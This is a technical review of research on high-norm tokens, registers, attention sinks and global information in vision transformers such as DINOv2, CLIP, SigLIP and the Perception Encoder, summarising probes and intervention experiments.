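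Researchers also disagree about whether registers hold information that the class token doesn't. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) argues that they hold useful additional information. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found no clear gain from adding the registers to a classifier that already had the class token and the mean of the patch tokens. Accuracy fell from 82.28% to 82.12% for the small DINOv2 model and rose from 86.62% to 86.74% for the large one. Replacing the class token with the registers lowered the large model's accuracy by only 0.04 points. The registers and the class token may hold overlapping information, but the experiment did not include a classifier with the patch mean alone, and the mean may account for most of that accuracy.

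### Which models show the effect

Darcet and colleagues called DINO the exception among modern vision transformers in lacking high-norm tokens. But the DINO model in their comparison of norms was a ViT-B, and DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens at that size either. Model size could explain the difference between DINO and DINOv2.

Model size does not explain the differences between model families. Darcet and colleagues had already noticed high-norm tokens in Base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* confirmed that they are common in models with fewer than 300 million parameters. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The result for the smallest DeiT-III model was less clear, because its token norms had a long tail but no separate group of outliers.

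The reassessment labelled the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm. This makes models easy to compare, but it also means that every model has "high-norm" tokens by definition, even DINOv2-S, whose norm maps look clean. DINOv2-S is a useful control. The table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) for a probe on a single patch token and for a probe on the vector each model uses to describe the whole image.

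| Model | Whole-image vector | Ordinary patch token | Longest 2% | Image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | class token | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | class token | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT-III-M | class token | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2-S | class token | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
| Swin-S | average | 74.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT-b2 | average | 69.3 | 63.5 | 80.9 |

In the first three models, the longest tokens carry clearly more information about the class than the other tokens, and they come from patches that resemble their neighbours. In DINOv2-S, the longest tokens carry hardly any more of it than the others.

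The loss of local information is less consistent across models. High-norm tokens were worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels in all four models with a class token, but the results for position varied. In DINOv2-G, a probe identified the exact position of 7.6% of high-norm tokens and 45.5% of ordinary ones, while in DeiT-III-M the figures were 7.1% and 7.5%. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe was right more often for high-norm tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), although its errors were larger on average. Ordinary tokens in DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B hold little information about position, so high-norm tokens had little of it to lose. DINOv2 is different because part of its training is predicting the content of hidden patches, which rewards tokens for keeping local information.

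The networks in the bottom two rows have no class token. Both have tokens with unusually high norms, but in PVT-b2 these tokens are worse than ordinary ones for classification. So the highest-norm tokens in a network without a class token do not necessarily summarize the image. These two networks also differ from the others in that their token grids shrink with depth, and Swin limits attention to windows.

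The PVT-b2 result is also odd, because the position probe was right for 100% of the high-norm tokens and only 37.8% of the others. The reassessment attributes this to the network's convolutions, which help preserve location information. The explanation may be simpler. The final grid has only 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so the 2% of tokens with the highest norms amounts to about one token per image. If that token were in the same place in every image, a probe could get every answer right just by recognising that the token was unusual, and the perfect score would not measure how well the token preserves local information.

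The reassessment also shows that a bright spot in an attention map does not always mark a high-norm token. The two coincide almost perfectly in DINOv2-G, the model that Darcet and colleagues studied most closely. In DINOv2-L, however, a patch can dominate the class token's attention without having a high norm at the output.

The training objective also seems to matter. Darcet and colleagues found no such spots in a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches. They suspect this is because its loss applies to each patch separately and doesn't require a description of the whole image. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found a handful of extremely large vector entries in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2 but not in the masked autoencoder. These comparisons can't isolate the cause, which would require experiments that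 change one thing at a time.

### Global tokens that agree with CLIP's class token

Researchers who wanted to use CLIP for segmentation found that its patch tokens were poor at telling regions apart, so they began by studying its attention. In *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Shao, Tian and colleagues (2024) tracked attention across the layers of a ViT-B/16. From about layer 6 to layer 11, the class token attended mostly to a few patches outside the main object, rather than to the object as they had expected, and so did all the other patches. The effect weakened somewhat in the last layer. Images with large plain areas, such as sky or sea, tended to have more of these patches.

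In *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Yan and Kang (2025) used CLIP's classification method to test whether such patches also describe the whole image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of short captions, one per class, and choosing the closest. Wang and colleagues did this with the class token, then with patch tokens, and counted how often the results matched.

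To decide which patches to call global, they multiplied together the attention weights that each token receives from all the patches, after scaling each weight by 100. If many of the weights are small, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent and turns into zero. A token passes only if the product stays above zero, which requires a reasonable amount of attention from nearly all the patches. By this criterion, global tokens first appear at block 6.

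On the VOC images, the global tokens agreed with the class token 75.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for a random token from the other patches. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset with 171 categories, the figures were 66.4% and 23.1%. Wang and colleagues averaged the class scores of all the global tokens in an image, so the comparison with a single random token is a little unfair. Averaging the scores of all the other patch tokens gave 51.6% on VOC and 47.1% on COCO-Stuff. The global tokens still agreed with the class token much more often, although their average included far fewer tokens.

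These percentages measure how often the global token and the class token yield the same label, even if that label is wrong. If the class token yields the label "horse" for a cow, a global token that does the same counts as correct. This is a suitable test of whether the tokens hold similar information, but high scores are easier to reach on uniform data. On Cityscapes, which contains only street scenes, agreement reached 97.9%, perhaps because the class token yields the same label for many of those images.

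### Does the network use what these tokens hold?

CLIP's global tokens thus resemble its class token in content, and the class token attends to them strongly. Several findings nonetheless suggest that the class token does not get its description of the image from them, at least in the later layers.

In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, in which two or three tokens per image have very high norms and draw much of the attention. In the final layers, they replaced these tokens and their likely substitutes with copies of nearby ordinary tokens. The image vector improved, which suggests that the class token no longer needed the content of the replaced tokens. When the model searched for the image matching a COCO caption, it ranked the correct image first 37.47% of the time, up from 35.33%. When it searched for the caption matching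 a Flickr30k image, it ranked a correct caption first 87.40% of the time, up from 85.10%. Lu and colleagues conclude that, in these layers, the high-norm tokens draw the class token's attention away from more informative patches.

There is also evidence that high-norm tokens pass on little through attention. Lu and colleagues found that once these tokens have formed, their value vectors are much smaller than average. Darcet and colleagues saw something similar in OpenCLIP, where maps of the patches' keys or queries had spots in the background, but maps of their values looked smooth even without registers. This explains why registers didn't help OpenCLIP with LOST, since Darcet and colleagues had used the values for that model.

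Lu and colleagues also removed high-norm tokens while they were still forming, and other patches took their place in a fairly predictable order. The network evidently needs some high-norm token, but it doesn't have to be a particular patch.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* argues that the very large entries act as constant biases, adding roughly the same values whatever the image shows. It makes the same argument about the registers in DINOv2, after an intervention that prevented them from collecting information about the input. This contradicts the idea that registers are a working memory, and is in tension with the finding in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that register features matter to the network's function.

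The constant entries are compatible with the probe results, however. The CLIP and DINOv2 models have fewer than four large entries, so the hundreds of others can still vary with the image and supply everything a linear probe needs. A token can therefore contain a good description of the image even if its main effect on the network is the same for every image. It remains doubtful whether the network retrieves this information, as Darcet and colleagues hypothesize. The swap between images described earlier would test this directly.

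### A large encoder without a class token

Bolya and colleagues found global tokens in the largest Perception Encoder, which has about 2 billion parameters. Unlike the smaller versions, this model has no class token and ends in attention pooling over patch tokens alone. Global tokens can therefore form in a CLIP-style network without a class token.

Up to layer 32 of 50, each patch attends mainly to its surroundings. At layer 33, all the other patches suddenly start attending to several background patches, and they continue to do so in later layers. Bolya and colleagues describe the last 18 layers as a decoder for global information.

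Bolya and colleagues discovered the global tokens while trying to explain why different tasks worked best at different depths. Tracking an object through a video without further training requires matching patches by local appearance. Tracking scores peaked at 56.8 in layer 32 and fell to 42.8 by the last layer. Segmentation and depth estimation, with a trained component on top, did best at layers 44 and 39. Bolya and colleagues infer that the global tokens collect useful information. The timing is consistent with this, but every other token also changes in those layers, and they identified the global tokens from attention patterns without training a probe on individual tokens. The evidence that single tokens hold whole-image content is therefore weaker in this model than in DINOv2 or CLIP.

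The global tokens in the largest Perception Encoder closely resemble those in models with a class token. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the tokens that later receive strong attention from the other tokens first attend strongly to the class token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* found the same order in DINOv2 ViT-g, where attention to the class token rises around layer 12, well before the tokens' norms do. The largest Perception Encoder has no class token, so its global tokens must form in some other way.

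Bolya and colleagues also found global tokens in SAM 2.1, a Meta model that outlines objects in images. They were considering it as a teacher that could help the Perception Encoder keep its patch tokens local. The global tokens formed the same regular grid in every image shown instead of following the background, which suggests that their placement depends on the architecture or the position signal rather than on the content of the patches.

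## Experiments on why patch tokens are taken over

Most of the experiments on DINOv2 and CLIP located unusual tokens in trained networks. To find out why such tokens form, researchers have since edited single neurons, restricted attention and trained networks with altered designs. This work has produced four explanations. A few neurons may write very large values into certain patches. Background patches may be an easy place for the network to represent the whole image. Patches may copy too much from the class token, or the network may need somewhere to put its attention because the attention weights have to add up to one.

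More than one of these explanations can be true, since some concern how a token becomes long and others concern why the network benefits from having such a token. Only some of them can apply to a network without a class token.

### Neurons that write the large values

The MLP in each layer consists of neurons, each of which computes an activation $a_n(z)$ from a token and adds its own output vector $w_n$ in proportion. Leaving out a constant term,

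$$\text{MLP}(z) = \sum_n a_n(z)\, w_n$$

Each neuron's output vector is fixed after training, and only its activation depends on the image. A token's vector can become very long if a neuron with a long output vector is very active on that token.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for such neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the largest patch norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and strong attention from the class token followed. Fewer than 10 neurons in that MLP were consistently very active on the high-norm patches. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the jump came after the MLP in layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons showed this pattern.

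Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. They selected the neurons automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions and keeping the top 10 in OpenCLIP and the top 45 in DINOv2. To try to move the effect to a patch of their choice, they copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to that patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch developed a high norm and drew the class token's attention, while the original patches lost both. Giving random neurons the same high activations did not have this effect. The result therefore depends on the register neurons' output vectors, which have unusually large entries in a few dimensions.

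The destination does not have to be a patch. Jiang and colleagues added a blank token of zeros to the input and moved the activations there, which gave a finished network a register without any retraining. They call it a test-time register. In DINOv2, it raised the object discovery score with LOST on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. A linear probe on ImageNet also gave similar results for the blank token and the patches it replaced:

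| Token in DINOv2 ViT-L | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Central patch | 73.3 |
| High-norm patch | 84.5 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 |
| Trained register | 83.1 |
| Class token | 85.6 |

The comparison does not include a blank token without the moved activations. Such a token might do well on this probe anyway, because it has no patch of its own to describe and can attend to the whole image in every layer.

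When high-norm activations are moved onto a patch, the network also evidently loses what that patch showed. Jiang and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP classifies the word instead of the object. The attack succeeded on 50.5% of the test images. When they moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing with a uniform colour (7.6%).

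Another experiment tested whether the network needs the high-norm tokens at all. Setting the register neurons in OpenCLIP to zero reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues then gave every attention head one additional key $k'$ and value $v'$, which belong to no token:

$$\text{out}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\, v_j + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}}$$

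They set $k'$ and $v'$ to the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although the added vectors were the same for every image. For this task, the network needed a fixed contribution to its attention layers, not the image information in the high-norm tokens.

The MLP's equation suggests why. Because the output vectors are the same for every image, the longest part of a high-norm token always points in nearly the same direction. Layer normalisation scales down the whole token, including the part that varies between images. If the constant part is ten times as long as the rest, the next layer receives a mostly constant vector, unless the normalisation's learned factors shrink the large entries.

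The vision-language model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B had the same average score over eight benchmarks, 46.2, when its language model received no high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues kept these tokens out by adding a test-time register to the image encoder and not passing the register on to the language model.

Register neurons explain how a token acquires a high norm, and the evidence is strong because moving the neurons' activations also moves the high norm. They do not explain why the neurons respond to plain background. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what attention layers or position information contribute. If a position embedding activated the neurons, for example, the same grid position could become a high-norm token in every image.

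### Background patches as a shortcut

Shi and colleagues look for the cause in the training objective. A label for the whole image does not indicate which patches contain the object, and attention lets any patch take in information from any other. Since photographs contain many background patches, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to spread information about the object into them, which the researchers call lazy aggregation.

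Each patch's score was the similarity between its final token and the class token. For convolutional networks, the average of all positions replaced the class token. The table gives the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's bounding box.

| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
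| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Images only (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |

Registers removed the high norms from the first two transformers but did not move the best-matching patch back to the object. The DINO transformer had no high-norm tokens, yet it scored similarly low. High norms therefore can't be the cause of the mismatch.

A score of about 43% does not by itself show a preference for the background. If all tokens resembled the class token equally, the proportion of top patches inside the box would roughly match the box's share of the image area. The distribution of patch scores is better evidence. In a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, most high-scoring patches were in the background, and object patches tended to score lower.

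The main experiment removed patches from the input image according to these scores and reran the same ViT-B/16. Removing the highest-scoring patches did not reduce accuracy, even when more than half of the image was gone, and sometimes raised it by 1.2 points. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The patches whose tokens best matched the class token therefore contained almost nothing the classifier needed, so those tokens must have obtained the class information from elsewhere in the image.

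This is good evidence that information spreads from the object to the background, but not that the network depends on the background tokens. If it did, removing them should hurt performance, unless other patches could take over. Lu and colleagues saw such replacements in CLIP when they removed high-norm tokens that were still forming, so the masking result doesn't settle whether the network depends on the background tokens.

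To test the causes they propose, Shi and colleagues changed the training. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10% and raised the share of images whose top patch fell inside the box from 44% to 52%. In a smaller transformer, limiting attention to local windows in four layers raised this share only from 50.1% to 52.1%, while doing so in every layer raised it to 59.8%.

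Both changes also reduced classification accuracy, from 62% to 55% with the larger patches and from 72.3% to 63.9% with windows in every layer. A less accurate network has less class information to spread, so the drop in accuracy may partly explain the better localisation. The four-layer version is a cleaner comparison because it lost only 0.6 points of accuracy, but its effect on localisation was small.

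The timing also suggests that the background shortcut and the high norms are separate effects. The share of top patches inside the box was already low at the start of training and only rose from about 42% to 44%, whereas Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens appeared in DINOv2 only after a third of the training. Shi and colleagues regard high norms as a late symptom of lazy aggregation, and their results are compatible with this view. However, the networks with registers and the DINO transformer show that the shortcut does not need high norms.

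### Copying from the class token

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* attributes the problem to the information patches receive from the class token. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the patches that later became unusual gave the class token up to 40% of their attention at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18 to 20.

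An earlier event need not be the cause of a later one, so the paper also limits the attention directly. If a patch's attention to the class token exceeds a cap $\Omega$, the intervention reduces it to the cap and scales up the patch's other weights so that they still add up to one:

$$\tilde{A}_{i0} = \min(A_{i0}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1 - \tilde{A}_{i0}}{1 - A_{i0}} \quad \text{for } j \geq 1$$

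With a cap of 0.1, for instance, a patch that gave the class token 40% of its attention now gives it 10%, and its other attention weights grow by half. The class token can still attend to the patches. The next table compares the average norms without a cap and with a cap of zero, which stops patches from attending to the class token at all. The affected patches are those that received unusual attention in the unmodified network.

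| Model | Affected patches, no cap | Affected patches, blocked | Ordinary background, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 478.4 | 53.12 | 50.09 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 522.96 | 124.13 | 49.27 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L | 108.80 | 89.22 | 23.69 |

In the largest DINOv2 model, blocking lowered the norm of the affected patches almost to the background level. In OpenCLIP, it lowered their norm by only 18%, leaving it nearly four times that of ordinary background patches. Intermediate caps gave intermediate norms in all three models, which strengthens the case that the reading contributes to the norms. But in OpenCLIP, most of the excess norm must come from something else.

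The intervention has several limits. The paper follows the same patches before and after the change, so other patches could have become high-norm instead, and an average over hundreds of background patches might hide a few that did. It also measures norms and attention without training probes on the affected tokens, so it does not show how much global information they lost. In the ViT-B/32 that Vilas and colleagues studied, patch tokens still identified the class after losing access to the class token. All the experiments use models already trained with unrestricted attention. Training a network from scratch without this path would test whether it causes the behaviour to develop.

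Blocking the path improved the patch tokens, although their highest norms fell only a little. On VOC 2012, OpenCLIP's segmentation score without further training rose from 33.35 to 40.51, compared with 35.13 for a test-time register. The high norms were therefore probably not the main reason for OpenCLIP's poor segmentation.

Register neurons and the class token could be part of the same process. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the strong reading at layer 15 comes shortly before the jump in norm at layer 17, and information from the class token might activate the neurons. Recording the neurons' activations while capping the attention would test this.

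*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) examines whether class and patch tokens should share all their weights. It reports that the normalisation before attention already makes the two kinds of token less similar, drastically so in DINOv2. The normalisation can do this because it scales each vector entry separately, and the two kinds of token have their largest values in different entries.

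Marouani and colleagues made this separation explicit by giving the class token its own normalisation weights. This increased the parameter count by 0.05% and raised DINOv2's average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Separating more of the weights raised the segmentation score by up to 2.2 points, with about 8% more parameters and no additional computation. Separate weights helped segmentation only in the first half of the network.

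The starting network already had an attention bias that suppresses high norms, so the gain came from reducing some other conflict between class and patch tokens, which fits the OpenCLIP result. However, the gain does not show that patches had been copying from the class token, because both kinds of token still attended to each other as usual.

### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that some sinks give a head somewhere to put its attention when no token is useful to it, but that other sinks have a different function. Both kinds can produce the same bright column in an attention map.

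A null sink has a value vector close to zero, so a token that attends to it receives almost no update from that head. Fesser and colleagues call this an adaptive NOP, after the "no operation" instruction in processors. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so every token that attends to it receives roughly the same nonzero update.

The attention equation explains why a null sink needs a small value vector. Suppose token $i$ gives the sink $s$ at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens can add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon V$, which leaves little room for them to cancel the sink's contribution:

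$$\lVert v_s \rVert \leq \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

With 95% of the attention on the sink, $V = 10$ and an output no longer than 0.1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.63. For a broadcast sink, the output is instead

$$\text{out}_i \approx A_{is}\, v_s$$

The updates for all tokens are then multiples of one vector, so the matrix of updates has a rank close to one. If every token gives the sink the same weight, they all receive the same vector and the differences between them don't change, so broadcasting doesn't have to erase local detail.

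Fesser and colleagues classified sinks in the largest DINOv2 model by the length of the value vector and the rank of the update. Most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected for null sinks. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and updates of rank close to one. In a version of the model with registers, most register sinks were null sinks and a smaller group were broadcast sinks, so both functions had moved to the registers.

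They then replaced the sinks' value vectors while leaving the attention weights unchanged. For null sinks, setting the value to zero or using a sink value from another image changed the final patch tokens little, but using an ordinary token's value disrupted them much more. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero changed the patch tokens substantially. Using a sink value from another image had a much smaller effect than using an ordinary token's value.

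This is close to the swap test that the studies of DINOv2 and CLIP lacked. It suggests that these heads depend on a sink that broadcasts a certain vector, but that the vector is largely the same for every image. The test can detect image-specific content where it exists. In a small network trained to copy one selected token's content to all the others, a swap in the second layer moved the output strongly towards the other example's content.

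The swaps do not rule out all use of stored image information, because they exchange only the values in individual heads. A whole token also passes through later MLPs, and several heads together could transmit small differences between images. But the swap results agree with those of Jiang and colleagues, who restored OpenCLIP's accuracy with fixed keys and values.

If null sinks exist because attention weights must add up to one, a network that has another way to reduce a head's output should not form them. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training a ViT-L with gates, which are learned factors that can reduce a head's output directly. Null sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, as predicted, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image when they added a separate path that collects information from all tokens and returns it to them, along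 with a penalty on shared updates in ordinary attention.

The softmax rule accounts well for null sinks but does not explain why networks broadcast a shared vector or why gating increases this broadcasting. Removing sinks did not reliably improve the network. Adding the separate path without gates left only 0.04 broadcast sinks per image, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. With both the separate path and gates, accuracy was 60.6%.

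### High norms without global information

A null sink does not need information about the image, so a network could in principle keep its highest norms and its global information in different tokens. One example is diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step and predict the content of every patch. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, studied versions that work directly on pixels.

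Without registers, the patch tokens in these networks had fairly uniform norms. When Starodubcev and colleagues added registers, some of the registers nevertheless developed very high norms. They suggest that patch tokens cannot take on such values because every patch contributes to the loss, whereas registers do not. The masked autoencoder also has no high-norm tokens, which is consistent with this explanation. Registers also improved the generated images. In the Base model, after 200 passes through the training data, registers lowered the FID score, which measures the distance from real images, from 7.39 to 5.30.

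Starodubcev and colleagues trained linear probes on individual registers after the fifth of 12 blocks. Accuracy was about 0.9 for the best registers and about 0.4 for others, but only about 0.02 for the registers with the highest norms. The attention maps of these high-norm registers also showed no meaningful regions, while those of some other registers highlighted a bird, its beak or the surrounding jungle.

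Networks of this type usually receive the desired class as an input, so some of the 0.9 may come from that label rather than the patches. Norm would still be a poor measure of global information, because the registers with the largest norms contained hardly any class information from either source. Starodubcev and colleagues call these registers norm sinks. They may also be null sinks, but showing that would require measuring their attention and value vectors.

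In DINOv2, by contrast, the same few tokens had high norms and did well on the probes. One possible reason is that the best diffusion model had 32 registers, enough for different tokens to specialise, whereas a network without registers has to take over a patch token for each function. The training tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate this cause. But it does mean that the highest-norm token in SigLIP 2 or any other encoder is not necessarily the one that describes the image.

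### What can apply without a class token

The largest Perception Encoder has global tokens and SigLIP 2 has high norms, but neither network has a class token. Copying from the class token therefore cannot, as stated, explain either finding, and neither can the conflict that Marouani and colleagues reduced with separate weights.

The theoretical argument in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* might still work in a modified form. It requires a token that keeps a stable direction and receives a fixed share of every patch's attention, but that token could also be a patch. Once one patch had become a strong sink, others could grow similar to it by copying from it. This would explain how global information spreads between patches, but not how the first sink formed.

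Register neurons do not need a class token, because an MLP processes each token separately. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated these neurons only in models with a class token. However, Starodubcev and colleagues found that high norms also formed mainly after an MLP in their diffusion transformers, which have no class token. They did not move the norms by editing individual neurons, so their evidence is less direct.

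Attention also has to go somewhere in both designs. In two DINOv2 models and OpenCLIP ViT-L, Fesser and colleagues found that the class token was the main sink in early layers and that patches took over later. The largest Perception Encoder has no class token, yet its patches attend mainly to their surroundings until layer 32 of 50. This does not fit the expectation that patches become sinks earlier when there is no class token. A network can apparently do without a shared sink for many layers, perhaps because nearby patches still contain useful information.

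The most direct evidence for the background shortcut comes from readouts that use only patch tokens. Shi and colleagues trained networks in which each entry of the image vector is an average over the $K$ patch tokens where that entry is most stable under smoothing. When $K$ equals the total number of patches, this is ordinary average pooling. They tested the caption-trained network on segmentation and the label-trained one on locating objects, both on VOC images.

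| Training | Patch tokens averaged | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Score on VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, ViT-B/16 | all 196 | 55.3 | 13.5 |
| Captions, ViT-B/16 | 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| Labels, ViT-B/32 | all 49 | 64.9 | 15.8 |
| Labels, ViT-B/32 | 7 | 64.8 | 32.1 |

Classification hardly changed, but the patch tokens became far better at showing where things are. This is probably because the gradients from average pooling push background tokens towards the correct label or caption too, whereas a selective readout sends no direct gradient for an entry to the tokens it leaves out of that entry. Taking the largest value of each entry, without smoothing, also gave a segmentation score of 71.9, so much of the benefit seems to come from not averaging every patch. However, the method discards a class token only after the encoder, so that token may still have taken part in the encoder's computation.

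Attention pooling, the readout in SigLIP 2, falls between these cases. The gradient that reaches a patch token through the readout is proportional to the token's weight in the probe's attention. The readout therefore does little to directly train a low-weight token to describe the image, and that token could serve as a sink in earlier layers with little effect on the pooled vector.

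## Fixed grid positions that attract attention in SigLIP

Like its successor SigLIP 2, SigLIP has learned position embeddings, attention pooling and no class token. Many vision-language models use it as their image encoder. SigLIP is a good model for testing whether a patch at a fixed position can take over the role of the class token, because the position embeddings let the network recognise the same grid position in every image.

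SigLIP has fixed grid positions that attract a large share of attention whatever the image shows. There is much less evidence that the tokens at these positions describe the image. Some SigLIP models also have unusual tokens whose positions vary from image to image, and these are easy to confuse with the fixed ones.

### Outlier tokens that look alike in every image

Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, studied unusual tokens in order to run encoders with less precise numbers. Eight-bit quantisation rounds each value to one of 256 evenly spaced levels. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 100, the levels have to cover everything from −100 to 100. The levels are then about 0.8 apart, so most values are rounded to one of just three. With the simplest form of eight-bit quantisation, the ImageNet accuracy of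 SigLIP-B/16 fell from 76.05% to 69.71%, and that of SigLIP 2 fell from 78.47% to 26.04%.

In SigLIP-B/16, large activations of single neurons inside the MLP first appear in the middle layers, on a few tokens per image. Kim and colleagues compared the neuron activations of these outlier tokens between pairs of images, using 64 ImageNet images and the layer that quantisation degraded most. The average cosine similarity was 0.89, compared with 0.26 for normal tokens.

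The same neurons are therefore very active on the outlier token in almost every image, which resembles the register neurons that Jiang and colleagues found in OpenCLIP and DINOv2. It does not follow that the outlier is always in the same place. Kim and colleagues explain the similarity by the size of the outliers and "the alignment of their locations", but their appendix shows that a location here is an entry in the vector, meaning a particular neuron. It has nothing to do with the patch's place in the image. Their argument starts from two unrelated vectors $x$ and $y$ and adds the same large number $C$ to entry $i$ of both:

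$$\cos(x + C e_i,\; y + C e_i) \to 1 \quad \text{as } C \to \infty$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a one at entry $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If the large number goes into a different entry of each vector, the cosine tends to zero instead. For example, two vectors of length 10 at right angles have a cosine of 0, and adding a new entry of 30 to both raises it to 900/1000 = 0.9. So a single shared neuron could produce a similarity as high as the measured one, even if everything else about the two tokens differed.

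Image content affects when these outliers form. When Kim and colleagues blacked out the background in a set of test images, the outliers appeared in earlier layers and grew larger. Removing the foreground instead hardly changed them. They suggest that the network needs several layers to identify patches without meaning, and that a blank background makes this easier. But large black areas are an unusual input, so the neurons may react to them for other reasons. Still, if position alone determined the outliers, blacking out the background should not have changed the layer at which they appear. The outlier tokens that Kim and colleagues show come from smooth background regions, as in DINOv2.

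Their remedy, RegCache, also tests what the network needs from these tokens. They searched 50,000 training images for the 100 tokens with the largest activations and averaged these tokens' keys and values from the middle layers onwards. For every new image, they gave the attention layers copies of this average and deleted the image's own outlier tokens. The table gives ImageNet accuracy (%) with eight-bit quantisation.

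| Change | SigLIP-B/16 | SigLIP 2 B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.71 | 26.04 |
| Delete outlier tokens | 42.41 | 69.06 |
| Add fixed keys and values | 74.37 | 23.82 |
| Do both | 74.38 | 72.35 |
| Full precision, no change | 76.05 | 78.47 |

Deleting the outliers lowered SigLIP's score by 27 points, but replacing them with fixed keys and values averaged over other images prevented the loss. The network therefore needs some keys and values in that role, but they don't have to come from the image itself. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result when they restored OpenCLIP's accuracy with a fixed key and value. In SigLIP 2, deletion alone improved the score, probably because the outliers were so large that removing them helped quantisation more than it harmed the attention layers. The best result for SigLIP 2 is still six points below full precision, so this experiment doesn't rule out a small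 contribution from image-specific content.

Kim and colleagues also tested segmentation with a quantised SigLIP-B/16. The outlier tokens scored 16.67 and the others 30.15, so the outliers seem to have lost much of the information about their own patches. This test cannot show whether they gained information about the whole image.

### The same cells in three cameras

The clearest case of fixed positions comes from robotics. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams compete to build programs that control a robot through simulated household tasks, such as making popcorn. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes an entry that connects a vision-language model with a SigLIP encoder to a smaller network that generates the robot's movements. The robot has one camera on its head and one on each wrist, and each camera image becomes a 16 × 16 grid of 256 visual tokens.

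To find out why the robot failed at some tasks, Larchenko and colleagues plotted how strongly the robot's action tokens attended to each part of each image. The plots for the previous year's model were nearly useless because the same few cells received high attention in every frame from all three cameras. The average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. The 12 most attended cells received 31.9% of all the attention on the images, compared with 4.7% if attention were spread evenly over the 256 cells. Cell (12,1) alone received up to 29% of the attention on the right wrist camera's image.

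The three cameras make a good control because they show different scenes at the same moment but share one encoder and one set of position embeddings. If a bright cell marked an object or empty floor, it would rarely appear in the same place in all three images.

Larchenko and colleagues traced the pattern to the position embeddings, which the encoder had learned before it was used in a robot. The embedding at (12,1) had a norm of 313, compared with a mean of 22, and most of that norm came from one entry. They call such cells content-free "parking spots" for attention. However, the maps show attention from the action tokens, which read the image only after the encoder has finished, so they do not measure how much attention the cells receive inside SigLIP.

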